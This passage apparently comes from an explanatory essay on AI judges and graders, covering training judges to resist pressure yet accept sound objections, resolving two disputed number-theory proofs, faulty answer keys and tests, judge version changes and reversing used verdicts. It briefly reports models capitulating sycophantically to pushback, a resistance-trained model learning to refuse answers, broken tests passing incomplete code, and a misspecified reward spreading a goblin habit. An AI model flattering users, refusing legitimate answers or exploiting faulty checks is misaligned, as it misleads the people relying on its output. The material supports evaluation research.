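Developers can also train the judge itself. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the models wrote several alternative replies that varied in how readily they agreed, and the discussion branched from each. A reply earned a point for giving the right answer, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. Training then favoured the higher-scoring of two alternatives that gave different answers. The researchers balanced the training examples between resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones.

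They also trained versions on only one kind of example. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B on a test where half the challenges were right. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 57% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 53% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 22% |
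| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 78% |

Training on resistance alone teaches a model to be stubborn. Keeping the answer is correct in every example, so the model can earn full reward without learning to tell a good argument from a bad one. In Mistral 7B, resistance training raised the share of right answers the model kept from 25% to 65%, but cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 66% to 22%. The 70B model didn't even get better at keeping right answers, probably because some training runs taught it to refuse to answer.

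A test that measures only resistance would not detect this. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the resistance-trained 70B model lost 0.4 points of accuracy, compared with 33 for the untrained model. The balanced model gained 0.2 points, but its break-even accuracy is only 78%. If 90% of the disputed answers were right, it would lose about 11 points overall.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what made the smaller Llama model change its answer after balanced training. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted the change. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference. A judge trained this way should not change its verdict just because an objection sounds confident, but it will still reject a correct objection if it gives the proposed answer a low probability.

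A later paper, *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), found the same trade-off. Models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27–47% of valid corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method, which rewards the reasoning that leads to an answer, accepted 65–80%.

*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) separated pressure from evidence by stating how reliable the user was, so the same disagreement deserved weight in one case and none in another. A model trained only to resist could withstand forms of pressure that were not in its training, but it responded to real evidence 1% of the time. Training on both kinds of case avoided this problem.

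Yang and Yeung's alternative needs no training. It runs the model a second time with the pressure removed from the prompt and the evidence left in, then adjusts the model's internal state in the first run to match the second. This method resisted pressure and followed evidence in essentially every test case. A version that needs only one run resisted pressure 73% of the time and followed evidence 97% of the time. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) also change the model's internal processing. They reduce its attention to words that apply pressure and increase its attention to words that carry evidence.

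Most operators can't change the internals of a commercial model, but they can edit its input. They can reduce an objection to its factual claim before passing it to the judge, which removes much of the pressure while keeping the argument.

### The two disputed proofs

An operator could combine these procedures as follows. The grader has failed both proofs and recorded its reasons. It failed the proof for 6 because the even number and the multiple of 3 might be the same number, and the proof for 24 because the last step doesn't follow. Each proof's author may object once.

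A separate model reduces each objection to a claim. The first is that any number divisible by 2 and 3 is divisible by 6. The second is that any number divisible by 4 and 6 is divisible by 24. A program then searches for exceptions. It finds none to the first claim, but finds that the number 12 is an exception to the second.

Three models from different companies then receive the task, the proof, the rubric, the program's result and the two positions. The positions appear in random order, with nothing to show which one was the verdict. The models vote without seeing each other's answers. A model that votes to pass must name the mistake in the case for failing the proof, and a model that votes to fail must name the step that doesn't follow.

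All three vote to pass the proof for 6, and they name the same mistake in the grader's objection. A number that is both even and a multiple of 3 is a multiple of 6, so the proof still holds in the case that worried the grader. When n is 6, for example, the product is 5 × 6 × 7 = 210, which is 35 × 6. The operator reverses the verdict.

Two models vote to fail the proof for 24 and cite the number 12. The third votes to pass it because n³ − n is divisible by 24 whenever n is odd. Throwing out the third vote because that model identified no mistake in the case for failing the proof would mean trusting a program to decide which reasons are relevant, so the operator sends the case to a mathematician without saying how the panel voted. The mathematician keeps the fail because the rubric requires every step to follow.

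The author can't object again but can submit a better proof. If n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is divisible by 4 and their product is divisible by 8. One of n − 1, n and n + 1 is a multiple of 3, and any number divisible by both 8 and 3 is divisible by 24. The grader treats this as new work, just as Claude Code's check treats a safer command after a refusal. The new proof should pass.

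## When the answer key, the rubric or the judge changes

A panel of fresh judges can't correct a mistake in the material they all receive. If the answer key lists the flawed proof for 24 as sound, three models that rely on the key will all reach the wrong verdict. A mistake like this usually affects many verdicts, including some that nobody has disputed, so the operator must also find the other affected verdicts.

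### Verdicts that a program misread

Sometimes the judge is right and a program records its verdict wrongly. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked a small Qwen model 50 trivia questions, disputed each answer in four ways, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the replies. Their first run recorded 190 replies as correct, ten as retracted and none as incorrect. It also put the accuracy of the model's first answers at 100%, which was impossible because Aamir and Bin Adil had read wrong answers in the transcripts. The program that read Claude's verdicts looked for "CORRECT" first, and since "INCORRECT" contains that word, it recorded every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT".

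Objections would probably never have exposed this error, because it only turned fails into passes, and people rarely dispute a pass. Testing the whole system on one answer known to be wrong would have revealed it immediately.

The repair was quick because Aamir and Bin Adil had stored the model's replies. Generating the replies took hours, but regrading a full set took minutes and about 1,000 calls to the judge.

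*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a similar problem that missing records made impossible to resolve. When pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better, accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But the program counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A, and the researchers had stored neither the raw replies nor a note of which ones were unreadable. Some of the gain may have come from replies becoming readable in later rounds, so the researchers concluded that they could not attribute the gain to the debate.

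### Wrong keys and faulty tests

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents' answers to 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics with experts' solutions. The researchers initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in all these cases. Astra's final score with web access was 49 out of 50. The researchers also expanded the answer key for two problems that had not fully specified their conventions.

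When a model disagrees with an answer key, the key is more likely to be wrong the more accurate the model is. Suppose 5% of a key's answers are wrong and a model never makes the same mistake as the key. The key is wrong in about 72% of their disagreements if the model is right 98% of the time, but in only about 10% if the model is right 54% of the time. An operator can check a key efficiently by having the strongest available model solve every problem before anyone is graded, then sending the disagreements to an expert. This won't catch errors that the model shares with the key. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

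Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. They attributed 308 apparent model errors to the following causes:

| Cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed question or answer key | 194 | 63% |
| Grader rejected a correct answer | 95 | 31% |
| Model was wrong | 19 | 6% |

The grader, a program that compares the form of two expressions, made one of its errors on a problem about the tension in a rope. The answer in the key was (√6 ÷ 18)P, and the model received no credit for the equal value P ÷ (3√6).

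On four of the benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. On one of these, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they removed 86 of 202 questions, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing questions that the model had failed could explain the whole rise, because the original score is equivalent to about 95.5 correct answers, which would be 82% of the remaining 116 questions. The removed questions were flawed, so removing them was reasonable, but any flawed questions that the model had passed stayed in.

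The physicists who audited CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, avoided this problem by checking questions whether or not the model had passed them. They repaired 29 of the 50 questions and removed one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader, which is better evidence that the benchmark had understated the model's ability.

Tests of computer code can fail correct solutions or pass faulty ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An AI-assisted review identified 27.4% as broken, and human engineers identified 34.1%. Some tests reject working code because it doesn't match details missing from the task description, while others check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers named insufficient checking as the main problem in 9.4%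 of all tasks.

Frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on this benchmark. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be deserved, but an audit of failures alone would not have covered any of them.

### Which old verdicts to decide again

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the key is wrong on ten of them. Models A and B both answer 80 of the other 90 correctly. On the ten, A gives the right answers and B makes the same mistakes as the key. The benchmark therefore gives A 80 points and B 90, although the correct scores are 90 for A and 80 for B. If A's developer disputes its ten marks and the operator corrects only those, the models tie at 90. B's developer has no reason to request a regrade, so the operator has to regrade B without being asked.

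A disputed verdict that reveals a general mistake should therefore reopen every verdict that the mistake could have affected.

| What changed | Verdicts to decide again |
|---|---|
| The program that reads verdicts | Every verdict it could have misread |
| The key for one question | Every answer to that question, including those that passed |
| A rubric clause that was a mistake | Every verdict that depended on the clause |
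| A rubric clause, because the operator now wants something different | All affected verdicts if people will compare old and new scores |
| The judge | All verdicts if people will compare old and new scores |

A verdict that was correct under an earlier rubric can stand if the operator labels it with that rubric's version. But the operator can't rank it alongside scores from the new rubric.

To find the affected verdicts, the operator needs a record of the output, the judge's full reply, and the versions of the key, rubric and judge. Storing these with the first verdict is much easier than reconstructing them later.

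### When a new judge takes over

A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate, so its disagreement with an old verdict is not enough to justify a reversal. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen 3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four sets of judging tasks. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a clear improvement in only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions. Both came from replacing the smallest Qwen model with the next one up, and none came from moving to a newer MiniMax release.

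A new judge can change many individual verdicts even when average scores barely move. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals, then compared the top 30% under each version.

| Change of judge | Share of the top 30% that changed | Excess over two runs of one version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 37% | 12 points |
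| Gemma 3 → 4 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 59% | 14 points |

The three changes call for different responses. Qwen 3.6 was mainly more lenient than Qwen 3.5, so an operator could correct the average by adjusting the scores. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The operator would have to score the proposals again, because two proposals with the same old score might deserve different new ones, and no conversion of old scores could reproduce Gemma 4's ranking. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores were useless for ranking them, though it still wrote specific comments on each.

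Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls before using it. When they tested the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the two judges gave different pass-or-fail verdicts on 12.5% of the 48 test proposals. On the larger set they differed on 33%, and adjusting the scores reduced this only to 19%. The small test correctly showed that GPT-5.5 was stricter, but it understated how many verdicts would change. An operator that needs individual verdicts to be comparable should regrade everything.

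A judge can also become less reliable without changing, because the models it grades change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct answer from two answers to an olympiad-style mathematics problem. Judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones. Training on the newer answers raised accuracy on the same test by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so outdated training was at least part of the problem, though the newer answers may also have been harder to judge.

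Judges trained on the newer answers did almost as well on the older ones, with changes in accuracy between −3.3 and +2.1 points. An operator could therefore use a retrained judge to grade old and new work by the same standard. However, most of the judges were less accurate on questions that had not appeared in their training, by up to 10.2 points.

### A judge that rewrites its own instructions

Some judges change as they work through a set of cases. In *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 chose the better of two answers to questions about images. After each verdict, the judge wrote feedback on its decision, and after every four cases it used this feedback to revise a set of general instructions. It then used the revised instructions to write criteria for each new case. It was not given the correct answers.

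On one benchmark, average accuracy rose from 62.9% with a fixed prompt to 74.5%, but on another it fell slightly, from 80.8% to 79.9%. So the later instructions are not necessarily better than the early ones.

Early and late verdicts are not comparable under this method because the judge reached them with different instructions. In a run of 1,000 cases, the first four come before any revision and the last four come after 249 revisions. If the operator submits all of one developer's work before another's, a difference in their scores may come from the instructions rather than the quality of the work. Jwa and colleagues ran the 1,247 cases of the first benchmark in three random orders, changing nothing else, and accuracy was 71.3%, 74.6% and 77.6%.

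Mixing the developers' work in random order would spread the effect fairly on average, but identical outputs could still receive different verdicts. It is better to let the judge revise its instructions on a practice set, test them on cases with known answers, and then freeze them for everyone. If grading has already begun, the operator should freeze the final instructions and regrade every case, including the early ones that nobody disputed.

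Jwa and colleagues also tested a version that revises its instructions only on cases where swapping the order of the two answers changes the verdict. Its accuracy on the first benchmark varied much less, between 67.4% and 68.0%, partly because the other verdicts all came from the same fixed prompt. Its average was lower than with constant revision but still above the original 62.9%. This version can't correct a verdict that is wrong in both orders.

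### After someone has used the verdict

A published score is fairly easy to correct, but the correction doesn't undo decisions people based on the score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to move from that benchmark to SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew the advice after finding broken tasks in Pro. Developers can switch again, but they can't recover the time they spent improving their models on faulty tests.

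A reward is harder to take back once a model has trained on it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and training spread the habit to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even without the "Nerdy" personality.

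The developer can undo the damage by going back to a copy of the model saved before the mistake and repeating the training since then, or by training the model out of the habit. A wrong answer key is especially harmful in training because it penalises the right answer every time the question comes up. Ansari and colleagues advise developers to expect some such errors in their feedback and to use training methods that tolerate them.

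Once an agent has acted on a wrong approval, for instance by sending private data to a stranger, the harm may be impossible to undo.

How much a reversal can repair determines when to pay for a careful check. Suppose 2% of verdicts are wrong, each wrong verdict does 100 units of harm, and a check costs 0.5 units and catches half of the errors without creating new ones. Checking every verdict before anyone uses it saves 1 unit per verdict on average, for a net gain of 0.5. Alternatively, the operator could wait and check only disputed verdicts. If people dispute 10% of verdicts and these include 60% of the errors, the results are as follows:

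| Harm that a reversal can still undo | Net gain from checking only disputed verdicts |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.07 |
| None | −0.05 |

With these figures, waiting for disputes is slightly better for a score that nobody has used, but much worse for a reward or an irreversible action. The operator can also make more harm repairable by backing up files before an agent deletes them or saving a copy of a model before each stage of training.
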